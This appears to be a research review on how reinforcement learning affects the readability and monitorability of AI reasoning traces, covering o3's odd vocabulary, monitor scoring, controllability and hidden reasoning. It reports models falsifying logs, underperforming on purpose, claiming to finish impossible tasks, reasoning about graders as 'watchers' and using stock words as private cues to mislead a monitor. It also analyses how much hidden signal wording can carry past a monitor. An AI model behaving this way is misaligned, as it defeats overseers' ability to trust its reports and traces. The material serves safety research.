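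### The case for starting conditions

People who have read traces from many developers often think o3 is the exception. They describe traces from Gemini, Grok, Kimi, GLM and various DeepSeek and Qwen models as much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. If greater capability or more reinforcement learning drove models towards private language, these models' traces should be at least as strange as o3's.

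On this account, a model's style depends mainly on the traces it saw before reinforcement learning, so readable examples lead to readable traces. Poor examples leave odd habits that training may strengthen. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that models mostly inherited "wait" from earlier data. It also suggests that o3's oddities are defects. Writing "disclaim" twice in a row uses extra tokens, so better training should make the text both clearer and shorter.

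Much of the support for calling o3 an outlier comes from people's impressions, which conflict with Jose's results for R1 and QwQ. One reader read hundreds of traces from open models, partly to reproduce those results, and couldn't find anything comparable without contriving it. The choice of questions might explain the difference, since the difficulty of the questions matters so much.

It is also unclear what counts as "default". A developer who selects or edits traces to give a model a readable start is already training on traces, just at an earlier stage. People who think drift is the default would count this as an intervention, while their critics would call it competent preparation. The two sides could therefore agree about what happened to a model but disagree about what it showed.

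### Did the developers of readable models train on traces?

Claude is the best-known model with readable traces, so how Anthropic trained it matters. The discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* gives several possible reasons why its traces are readable. One is that users may be reading summaries. Anthropic said it summarised only about 5% of traces from Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but it may summarise more often for later models. Summaries can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had readable traces and no summariser. Another possible reason is that Claude's traces are usually much shorter than o3's.

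Training is the other main candidate explanation. Anthropic put some direct pressure on traces before the Claude 4.5 series. It then ended the deliberate pressure, but fine-tuned later models on text from the earlier ones. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how Anthropic also exposed some traces to its reward system by accident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that the accidents were not the main influence, and thinks that Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answers, so training on the answers carries over to the traces.

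Claude is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning leaves traces readable when nobody interferes. But the history doesn't prove that pressure on the traces made them readable. A grader given a trace without instructions to judge its clarity wouldn't obviously reward plain English. Moreover, Greenblatt is concerned that Claude puts less of its reasoning into the trace, which is a separate issue from style.

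Astra could be a useful counterexample. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's traces, and the published samples are in complete sentences. But Astra was given instructions about how to write those samples, and it is unusually good at following such instructions. Traces written without them would be more informative, as would a description of the data Astra learned from before reinforcement learning.

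A controlled experiment could distinguish between the explanations. A developer would start with a model whose traces are readable and run a long course of reinforcement learning that rewards only the answers, ignoring their style and the traces. If traces drift by default, they should become steadily harder for outsiders to follow, whereas the starting-conditions account predicts that they will stay readable. Repeating the run from an odd starting style would show how much the start matters. The runs would have to be long and the problems hard, since Meta saw gibberish decline before it increased.

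### Did safety training cause o3's repetition?

Many early arguments about o3 relied on its most extreme passages, in which it kept repeating words like "disclaim" and "illusions". At first, even researchers who had studied the traces closely blamed capabilities training for this repetition. They changed their minds after seeing that versions of o3 from before safety training already had odd words and clipped grammar but lacked the extreme repetition.

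The likely cause is therefore the safety stage, which included SFT on traces. OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. Nobody has shown how this could lead to repetition. One guess is that some of the example traces already contained the odd words, and that training the model to imitate them word by word may have made it use those words more often.

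Given this finding, people who expect drift by default can no longer cite the repetitive passages as evidence of what rewarding answers does. Their opponents can't dismiss o3 just because the repetition looks useless, since the earlier version was also hard to read. Some of them still consider it less legible than R1-Zero. The finding also weakens the assumption that training on traces makes them more readable, since here it seems to have made them less so.

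OpenAI could largely settle the question by running the same prompts through the versions from just before and just after safety training and counting repeated words per 1,000 tokens. To find the cause, it could repeat the safety stage with its example traces rewritten in plain English. The repetition would disappear if the wording of the examples caused it, and remain if something else about that stage did.

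### Did later OpenAI models inherit o3's style?

GPT-5's odd vocabulary would be a second case of drift if it had developed independently. If GPT-5 learned the words from o3's traces, or grew out of the same model as o3, the two are closer to one case.

o3 and GPT-5 share at least three unusual words, "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow", which suggests a common source. If two unrelated models each picked up 20 odd words at random from 10,000 candidates, they would share an average of 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04 words. Models don't pick up words at random, and similar pretraining could lead two of them to the same ones. But separate training runs can easily settle on different phrases, so such a specific overlap is better evidence of inheritance than of independent drift.

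Filtering out the strange traces before training a new model might not have been practical for OpenAI. If nearly all of o3's traces contained some odd wording, a filter strict enough to remove the habit would have left little to train on.

Counting how often "marinade" appears at the very start of GPT-5's reinforcement learning would be a good test of where the word came from. If it was already common, the model got it from earlier data or from an earlier model. If it was rare and then became common, the training itself reinforced it. A training run without any o3 text could then show whether the word would have appeared anyway.

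The non-Latin words in GPT-5.3-Codex need a separate explanation, because their rate was about 34 times that of GPT-5, and a pattern inherited unchanged from o3 through GPT-5 would not produce such a jump. OpenAI could look for the cause by tracking the rate across the model's training. If the rate rose from around 0.01% during reinforcement learning, that would be evidence of drift that began after o3. A rate that was already high when reinforcement learning began would point to the data or the model that GPT-5.3-Codex started from.

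## Does uniform phrasing make monitoring easier?

Odd vocabulary matters to a monitor only if it hides something the monitor is meant to detect. A repetitive style might even help, because departures from it should be easier to notice. The most direct evidence comes from two small models, which were generally easier to monitor at the points in training when their next-token choices were more certain. This is only a correlation, and another experiment produced traces that were extremely uniform and very hard to monitor.

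### The argument from a stable norm

Most traces are harmless, so even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 trace in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of the bad traces but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 traces, it flags 95 bad ones and 4,995 harmless ones. A person checking the alarms reads, on average, more than 50 traces for each bad one.

Some of those false alarms might come from unusual but innocent wording. If the model's phrasing became more uniform, there would be less of this wording, and the monitor could learn what a normal trace looks like. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of real alarms from about 2% to about 9%:

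| Bad traces caught | False-alarm rate | Bad traces flagged | Harmless traces flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |

The last row shows what happens if the bad traces also take on the normal style. Alarms are still more reliable than they were at first, but the monitor now misses half of the bad traces. Reinforcement learning could easily have this effect, because a model that fools the answer checker gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so the same phrases can spread to both kinds of trace.

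Researchers could test the argument by having a second model rewrite each of a set of honest and cheating traces twice, once in a single house style and once in a range of styles, without changing the content, and then comparing false alarms at the same catch rate. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) are the most relevant studies, but neither includes a test like this. The practical gain might be small. Guan and colleagues mention that false alarms had not been a big bottleneck when OpenAI monitored internal use of its coding agent, Codex, for deception.

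### Three kinds of evaluation

To score a monitor, researchers need to know the truth about each case, such as whether the model cheated. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built 13 evaluations that establish this in three ways.

*Outcome-property evaluations* use tasks where the result shows what the model did. For example, a programming task might require a running time that no program can achieve. If the tests pass anyway, the model must have tampered with them, and the monitor should find signs of the tampering.

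*Process evaluations* use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. One problem asks how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, is moving if it travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three ways to solve it, one of which uses the Lorentz factor from special relativity. If the model's answer is right, it almost certainly took one of these routes. The monitor has to find evidence of one in the trace, so a trace with only general remarks about checking the work would fail.

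*Intervention evaluations* change the prompt and test whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, researchers might add to a multiple-choice question that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model then picks D much more often, the hint must have caused some of those answers, and the monitor should be able to detect this from the traces. The researchers tell the monitor that the model saw the hint even when the model didn't, because otherwise the monitor could rely on the presence of a hint and ignore the reasoning.

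### The g-mean² score

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly leaves alone. Then

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and is honest on 400, and the monitor flags 80 of the cheating traces and 40 of the honest ones. The TPR is 0.8, the TNR is 0.9 and g-mean² is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

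F1, a more common measure, combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct. In this example F1 is 0.73. If the model had been honest on 4,000 tasks and the monitor had made mistakes at the same rates, F1 would be only 0.28, while g-mean² would still be 0.72. Guan and colleagues rejected F1 because models cheat at different rates, and a model shouldn't look harder to monitor just because it cheats less.

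However, g-mean² is a poor measure of the burden of false alarms in real use. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% in the earlier example removes four fifths of the harmless traces that a person has to read, but raises g-mean² only from 0.90 to 0.94. If uniform phrasing did reduce false alarms, a developer who tracked only this score might hardly notice.

Intervention evaluations need a modified TPR, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. Given that 60-point increase, the hint must account for at least 0.60 / 0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% or more of them gets a TPR of 1, and one that flags 60% gets 0.60 / 0.71, or 0.85. This measure is generous, because the model in their example followed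 the hint in 80 of every 100 attempts, and a monitor could get a TPR of 1 after catching only 60 of those 80.

For the true negative rate (TNR), the researchers take the geometric mean of the rates with and without the hint, so that a monitor can't offset poor performance in one condition with easy successes in the other. Process evaluations have no reliable negatives, since a model can follow a valid route and still make an arithmetic mistake. The researchers therefore set the TNR to 1 for these evaluations, so process scores don't count false alarms.

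### Two large training runs at OpenAI

In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues scored successive checkpoints from two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs, using early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Average monitorability rose at the start of both runs and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable drop in the middle of the Codex-Max run. They conclude that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability, but caution that they studied only two runs and that much larger ones could turn out differently.

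On average, o3's score did not fall during capabilities training, even as its odd vocabulary spread. This suggests that words like "overshadow" were not hiding information the monitor needed. But the monitor was GPT-5, which uses some of the same odd words. Guan and colleagues tested only OpenAI models as monitors, and they acknowledge that shared quirks may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's models. A monitor from another company might have done worse with o3's reasoning.

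Monitorability correlated more closely with trace length than with the amount of training. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, probably because they contain more of the reasoning. But o3's scores fell on three of the simpler tests. On two of them, its traces had also become shorter. On the third, a test for deliberate underperformance, o3 had almost stopped underperforming, so the score was mostly noise. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan and colleagues released most of their datasets and added a filter for such noisy cases.

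They also rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for traces that made its later actions hard to predict, to check that their tests would detect a drop in monitorability. Monitorability fell sharply, at first because the traces became much shorter. It kept falling after the length levelled off, as the traces became single filler words such as "Weasel". These traces were almost as uniform as possible, but the researchers thought it unlikely that the words were a code, so they probably contained nothing for a monitor to find.

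Uniform phrasing can make monitoring easier only while the trace still contains information about what the model is doing. Anwar and colleagues trained for this directly by rewarding traces that carried information about the model's own output. They chose three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

### Gains early in training

Xiong and colleagues studied how ordinary RLVR affects monitorability when nobody is trying to change it. They trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model previously trained on R1's traces. Each run lasted 800 steps of GRPO on mathematics, code, science, instruction following (prompts with requirements a program can check) or a mixture. The models were rewarded for correctness, with a small bonus for the right format.

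Most of the study's tests put a wrong answer in the prompt as a hint. One version credited it to a Stanford professor, another showed what looked like leaked grading code, and a third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answers. A larger Qwen model then read each trace and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. It was instructed to say yes only if the trace explicitly mentioned the hint, so monitorability in this study largely means mentioning the hint when using it.

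The average gains in g-mean² for the two models were:

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gain is the "free gift" of the title, since the reward did not target it. The table probably exaggerates the contrast between early and late training. The first column uses the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, so chance fluctuations inflate it, and the second column measures progress from that inflated peak. Even so, the rapid early rise is consistent with what Guan and colleagues saw in the two OpenAI runs.

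The gain in monitorability also depended on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions and much more on code and on the test for deliberate underperformance. Adding instruction-following data to the other three kinds raised the peak score from 0.542 to 0.633 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.500 for the smaller model. Saving that data for a second stage gave the highest peak scores, 0.639 and 0.566, though those runs lasted 1,200 steps instead of 800. *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, a case study that hid wrong answers in a question's metadata, also found that training recipes affect this kind of behaviour in unexpected ways, and not always in the same direction.

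Performance and monitorability were positively correlated for some subjects and negatively correlated for others, and the pattern differed between the models. The smaller model became highly monitorable after training on instruction following alone, while its performance on other tasks got substantially worse. Among models that had not trained on instruction-following data, those that followed instructions better were no more monitorable, and were sometimes less so.

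### Is the narrowing responsible?

Xiong and colleagues suggest that monitorability improves partly because the model settles on a narrower set of reasoning patterns, which are easier to monitor. To test this, they measured the average token entropy of ordinary responses at each checkpoint and compared it with monitorability. In most cases, lower entropy went with higher monitorability, with a correlation of about −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions.

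This is the closest anyone has come to answering the question, but checkpoints from one training run are poor evidence of causation. Entropy tends to fall during training, and monitorability tends to rise early on. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other. A better test would keep entropy high during training, using one of the methods that do this with little loss of accuracy, and check whether monitorability still rises.

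The researchers have some indirect support from runs on problems of different difficulty. They trained the smaller model on three sets of mathematics problems and scored its monitorability on four kinds of test:

| Training problems | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Science tests | General tests | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Mixed | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
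| Hard | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Xiong and colleagues think the hard problems gave the model too few correct answers to learn from, so its habits never narrowed. That fits the idea that narrowing makes monitoring easier. But the model trained on hard problems also performed much worse in general, so it differed from the others in more than its habits. Much of the gap comes from the mathematics tests. Without them, the average is 0.25 for hard problems and 0.35 for the mixed set.

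Another finding complicates the case that uniformity helps monitoring. A transformer's *attention weights* measure how much it draws on each earlier token when producing the next one. At the more monitorable checkpoints, both the trace and the final answer gave more attention to the prompt, but the answer gave less attention to the trace. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability". A model might score well because its trace mentions whatever is in the prompt, including hints, even though the trace has little effect on the answer. This could also be why instruction-following data worked so well, since it trains a model to attend to every detail of a prompt.

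Attention weights are weak evidence about causes, so the researchers also tried changing the trace. They took traces from a stronger model, altered the conclusion at the end and checked whether the final answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the checkpoints with higher monitorability also followed the altered traces more faithfully on most subjects. For the smaller model, this held in mathematics but varied elsewhere. The evidence that more monitorable models rely more on their traces is therefore mixed, though somewhat stronger for the larger of these two small models.

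The attention result helps identify the kind of uniformity involved, because traces that draw more on the prompt are probably not turning into templates that fit any problem. In terms of the entropy decomposition, these models seem to have reduced variety within each prompt while keeping the differences between prompts. Token entropy alone can't distinguish this pattern from template collapse, which would be much harder to monitor.

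Trace length also complicates the answer. When Xiong and colleagues raised the response limit during training from 4,096 tokens to 8,192, the smaller model's average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, though its performance improved slightly. Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are easier to monitor, but they mostly let already trained models reason for longer, whereas Xiong and colleagues changed the limit during training. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a loose limit encourages rambling, repetitive traces, whereas a tight one might leave only the useful steps.

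### When the model needs its trace

Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity applies whatever style a model writes in. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues examined tasks that a model can't do without its trace. According to Xiong and colleagues, the results show that traces are easier to monitor when a task requires real multi-step computation.

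The failures that Guan and colleagues found fit this. They looked for cases where the monitor missed misbehaviour in their outcome-property tests, and nearly all of the apparent misses were labelling mistakes. The exceptions came from tasks that the model could not complete because its tools were broken or information was missing, where it claimed to have done the work anyway. A lie like that takes almost no reasoning, so the trace may show no sign of it.

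Xiong and colleagues found that harder problems were less monitorable, although the same argument might suggest the opposite. Both of their models were easier to monitor on small logic puzzles than on large ones, and on ordinary science questions than on graduate-level ones. This is probably because a hint makes the reasoning unnecessary. When a problem is beyond the model, it can take the answer from the hint without explaining why. Monitorability depends on whether the model needs the trace for what it actually does, which may be much easier than the task it was set.

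This limits how much phrasing can help or hinder monitoring. When a harmful act takes many steps of planning, the plan has to appear somewhere in the text, and a monitor may find it whether the sentences around it are varied or repetitive. Uniform phrasing should help most with misbehaviour that shows only in small details, such as a missing check or an odd phrase, but no one has shown that it does.

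### Can a model change its trace on request?

A stable norm is useful only if the model can't imitate it while misbehaving. Researchers can't easily measure that ability directly, because current models seldom try to deceive their monitors. Instead, they measure CoT controllability by asking a model to change its trace in a simple way and counting how often it succeeds.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) describes tests in which 13 reasoning models had to solve benchmark problems while following an instruction about their traces, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a word central to the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed trace instructions 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for instructions about its answer. No leading model exceeded 15.4% on trace instructions. The models had usually understood the instruction, since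 they often mentioned in the trace that they were breaking it and then kept breaking it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised compliance by up to 4 percentage points.

Larger models had somewhat more control, and all the models had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also reduced control. The controllability of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics.

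Uniform phrasing might be part of the reason. As a model's usual wording becomes more probable, an instruction to write differently has to change the probabilities more to have an effect. If so, the same process that makes traces repetitive would also make them harder to fake, which would help monitoring. But the OLMo result also has a more ordinary possible explanation, which is that a model trained only on mathematics gets no practice at following instructions about style and may get worse at it. OpenAI says it does not yet understand why controllability is low, or whether it will stay low.

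Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data "can increase CoT controllability". This result and the March one appear to conflict, but they can both be true if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the training rewards. Tomek Korbak and Micah Carroll worked on both studies. The March result describes particular training runs, and the clearest case is one small open model learning mathematics. The November result concerns what reinforcement learning can do, and it covers a wider range of influences, including pretraining, architecture and training on text from other models.

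Rewarding a model for obeying detailed instructions might also teach it to obey instructions about its trace, which training on mathematics would not do. Training on text written by an earlier model could pass on that model's habits, good or bad. Both explanations are guesses. If the first is right, there would be a trade-off, because instruction-following data gave Xiong and colleagues their best monitorability scores but may also be the data most likely to teach a model to control what it writes. They didn't measure controllability, so their results can't show whether it rises with monitorability.

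The November study also tracks how much models can do without writing any reasoning, which improves as base models get better at predicting text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) documents the same pattern. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute has tested new models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The reassuring results from 2025 and early 2026 are therefore a poor guide to the newest models, whatever their phrasing.

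### Moving a monitor to the next model

A monitor that has learned one model's phrasing may be badly wrong about another's. In Kou and colleagues' counts, some models use "wait" constantly and others hardly ever. A monitor that had learned to expect "wait" before every correction could treat its absence as suspicious and flag almost everything written by a model that rarely uses the word.

Suppose a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate is moved to a new model, and the rate rises to 20% because the new model's normal style differs from the one the monitor learned. If 1 trace in 1,000 is bad and the monitor still catches 95% of bad traces, the share of alarms that are correct drops from about 9% to 0.5%. The monitor would have worked better if it had not been fitted so closely to the first model's style.

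Existing studies provide little evidence about this risk because their monitors tend to be related to the models they read. OpenAI monitors read OpenAI traces. Xiong and colleagues checked their monitor against a second one, but both monitors were Qwen models, as were the models they read. The two monitors' scores had correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 on most subjects and 0.62 on code.

Before deploying a new model, developers can fairly easily run the monitor on a large sample of the model's harmless traces and adjust the threshold until the false-alarm rate is acceptable. It is much harder to find out how many bad traces the monitor would still catch, because that requires examples of the new model misbehaving in its own style, and a well-behaved model produces very few.

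## What can uniform phrasing hide from a monitor?

A monitor fitted to a model's usual style tends to pass text in that style. That is a mistake if familiar words have changed their meaning, if the choice between equivalent wordings carries a message, or if the important reasoning is missing from the text. Researchers have observed words changing meaning during the training of a real product and have measured decisions that models reach without writing them down. There is much less evidence that ordinary training produces encoded messages.

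### Ordinary words for overseers

o3 picked up conspicuous words like "overshadow" and, at the same time, a vocabulary that was much easier to overlook. In *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed the model through part of its capabilities training and looked for *metagaming*, their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, a model asked to fix a program might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work.

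Early in this training run, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five tests of its alignment. Later in the same run, it used them more often and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever was judging it, rather than anything in the scenario.

Word counts are little help in finding familiar words that a model uses in an unusual sense, so the researchers had to find them by hand. In a trace about a game, for example, a sentence about what the scoreboard will show would look natural even if the model meant its own grade.

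Such a shift in meaning would be easier to correct if the model used each word consistently. If "watchers" always meant the model's overseers, a developer could fix the misreading everywhere by adding one line to the monitor's instructions. But a word list from one checkpoint may be wrong for the next, and some terms, such as "Redwood", never have a single consistent meaning.

### Did the model stop, or only stop mentioning it?

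Over the same stretch of training, the model increasingly wrote that it might be in an alignment test, from 2% of such tests to 20.6%. Its training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero, so the model wasn't calling every test an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer traces don't explain the increase, because it also occurred in a test where the reasoning length barely changed.

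One comparison suggests that the model's incentives affected how often it mentioned being evaluated. On the questions where a high score would block deployment, these remarks became much more common over training. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya said instead that a *low* score would block deployment, the remarks showed no such rise, although the model still had the information that it was being evaluated.

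The released version of o3 had gone through further training, including safety training, and the effect on metagaming varied greatly from test to test:

| Test | Traces with metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
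| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The log test was a clear success in one respect, because the model almost stopped falsifying logs. But it also stopped writing about oversight. It may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to leave its reasoning about the grader out of the trace. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say which. The count of references to oversight could also have fallen because the model switched to terms that the automated grader didn't recognise.

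The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it expects a check may behave badly when it expects none. Researchers could investigate this without relying on the trace by varying how likely a check seems and seeing whether the falsification rate changes too. The researchers tried something related by adjusting the model's internal activations along a direction meant to separate evaluation from deployment. The results were mixed. On some tests, moving the activations either way along that direction removed the misaligned actions, so the model was probably using some distinction other than evaluation versus deployment.

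Uniform phrasing doesn't help a monitor tell which explanation is correct. If the trace had moved from open speculation about graders to a standard sequence of planning, writing and checking, it would look more regular and less suspicious whichever one was correct.

### How much room does fixed wording leave?

Encoded reasoning needs a choice between wordings. If a model can express a thought in only one way, the wording can't carry anything beyond the thought itself. Information theory makes this precise. Let *Z* be the trace, *M* the meaning that a reader takes from it, and *S* something the model might be hiding, such as whether it believes it is in a test. The information about *S* that is in the wording but not in the reader's understanding is

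*I*(*S*;*Z*|*M*) = *H*(*Z*|*M*) − *H*(*Z*|*M*,*S*) ≤ *H*(*Z*|*M*)

The inequality holds because entropy can't be negative. *H*(*Z*|*M*) is the uncertainty about the exact wording that remains once the meaning is known, so hidden content can't exceed it.

Suppose a trace has 100 sentences, and the model could word each one in four equally likely ways without changing what a reader understands. The choice of wording can then carry 2 bits per sentence, or 200 bits in total if the choices are independent. If training makes one of the four wordings 97% likely and the others 1% each, this capacity falls to 0.24 bits per sentence, or 24 bits in total. If the model always uses the same wording, it falls to zero.

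Uniform phrasing therefore leaves less room for a code, which is probably the best theoretical argument for welcoming it. However, 24 bits is still plenty for a short message, and a decision about whether to cheat takes only one. Longer traces also leave more room. The plain GRPO run in which Jin and colleagues saw entropy collapse ended at 0.018 nats per token, so a 10,000-token trace at that rate would have about 180 nats of entropy, or 260 bits. Much of this would come from differences in meaning or from chance, so 260 bits is a loose upper limit on what a code could carry.

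There is also a difficulty with how people measure variety. The natural check is to run the same prompt many times and see whether the wording changes. Suppose wordings A and B mean the same to a reader, and the model receives two kinds of prompt equally often:

| How the model chooses its wording | Variety when one prompt is repeated | Variety across prompts, *H*(*Z*\|*M*) | Content the reader misses |
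| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A or B at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A for one kind of prompt, B for the other | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Only the model in the last row sends a signal, yet on repeated prompts its wording is just as uniform as that of the model that always writes A. The random model's wording varies the most and carries no signal. Low variation on one prompt, which Zhang and colleagues' per-problem measures record, therefore does not rule out a hidden signal.

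A better check would compare traces that come from different prompts but mean the same thing to a reader, and test whether the remaining differences in wording predict anything the monitor is meant to detect. Even then, a difference could be harmless. For example, a model may use "note that" in geometry and "observe that" in algebra because the textbooks it learned from use those phrases.

The bound also doesn't account for a reader who misunderstands the text. Suppose a model always writes "watchers" to mean its graders, and a reader always takes the word to mean characters in the story. The reader's interpretation then determines the wording, so *H*(*Z*|*M*) can be zero. No information is missing from what the reader received, even though the reader misinterprets the word every time.

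### Have models encoded reasoning in ordinary text?

Models can learn to hide information in their text, according to two studies cited in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026). Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained models to encode reasoning steps in text without readers noticing, and found that the risk grew with model size. Mathew and colleagues (2024) found that badly specified rewards could lead models to communicate covertly without anyone intending it, and that rewording the messages was not a sufficient defence.

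Baherwani and colleagues mostly failed to produce hidden reasoning with reinforcement learning. They gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, two questions in one prompt, and tested whether its reasoning about the first question could carry information it needed for the second. They tried several rewards that should have encouraged this, but each time the model found an easier way to score well. In one version, it wrote an empty first trace and still answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Removing that trace lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy, so the result depended on having something in that position, regardless of its content.

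A weaker effect appeared when the researchers rewarded the model for answering correctly while misleading a second model that read its trace. The trained model learned to use common hesitation words, including "wait", as private cues about which parts of its own trace to rely on. The second model interpreted these words in their usual sense and was misled. The result shows that a stock phrase can acquire a private function without looking any different, but it doesn't show that this happens under ordinary RLVR, because the reward here directly targeted misleading a reader. A monitor can't treat every "wait" as suspicious, since the word is so common in many models' traces.

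The best recent test on a leading model was also negative. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to do a software task while secretly solving an unrelated mathematics problem and hiding the answer in its code. Astra normally needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. It solved some of them during the software task, but a monitor with access to the trace and the actions always noticed the mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve some of the same problems openly, but nearly always failed when it had to solve them secretly alongside another task.

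OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text. That is a reasonable reading, but the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than looking for an unknown kind of misbehaviour. The test also covered only one set of tasks and one kind of prompting, so Astra's failure to hide its reasoning when instructed to doesn't prove that it can't.

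If a model does encode its reasoning, a monitor may not have to rely on the text. Baherwani and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which Fang and Marks trained a model to reason in a cipher, then reconstructed the hidden reasoning from the model's internal activations.

### Answers settled before the trace ends

Even when every word has its usual meaning, a trace can also mislead about whether the model has already reached its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call a trace *performative* if the model is confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out.

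They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions, and used three methods to find out when the final answer became predictable:

- A *probe*, which is a small classifier, predicted the answer from the model's internal activations up to that point.
- *Forced answering* cut the trace off and made the model choose an answer immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and reported which answer the model had reached, if any.

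On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the first step, while the monitor became accurate only later, once the text indicated the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

To summarise this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the course of the trace. A value near 0 means that the monitor learned about the answer at the same pace as the method reading the model's internals or forcing an answer:

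| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's reasoning on the hard questions looks almost entirely genuine by this measure. The result for gpt-oss is less reassuring, since its value on hard questions is still about half its value on easy ones. Among R1 and the smaller models trained on its traces, larger models generally had a decodable answer earlier, presumably because they started with more knowledge.

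In one example, R1 was asked about a historical term. The probe was more than 90% confident of the answer before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. A model could fill text like this with stock phrases of deliberation without losing accuracy. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original performance.

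The gap is partly due to the monitor's instructions, which let it reply that the trace didn't yet show an answer. This discouraged it from working out the answer itself. A monitor allowed to use its own knowledge would have guessed many of the easy answers immediately. The experiment measures how late in the trace the model's choice becomes clear, and a delay on a history question is harmless in itself.

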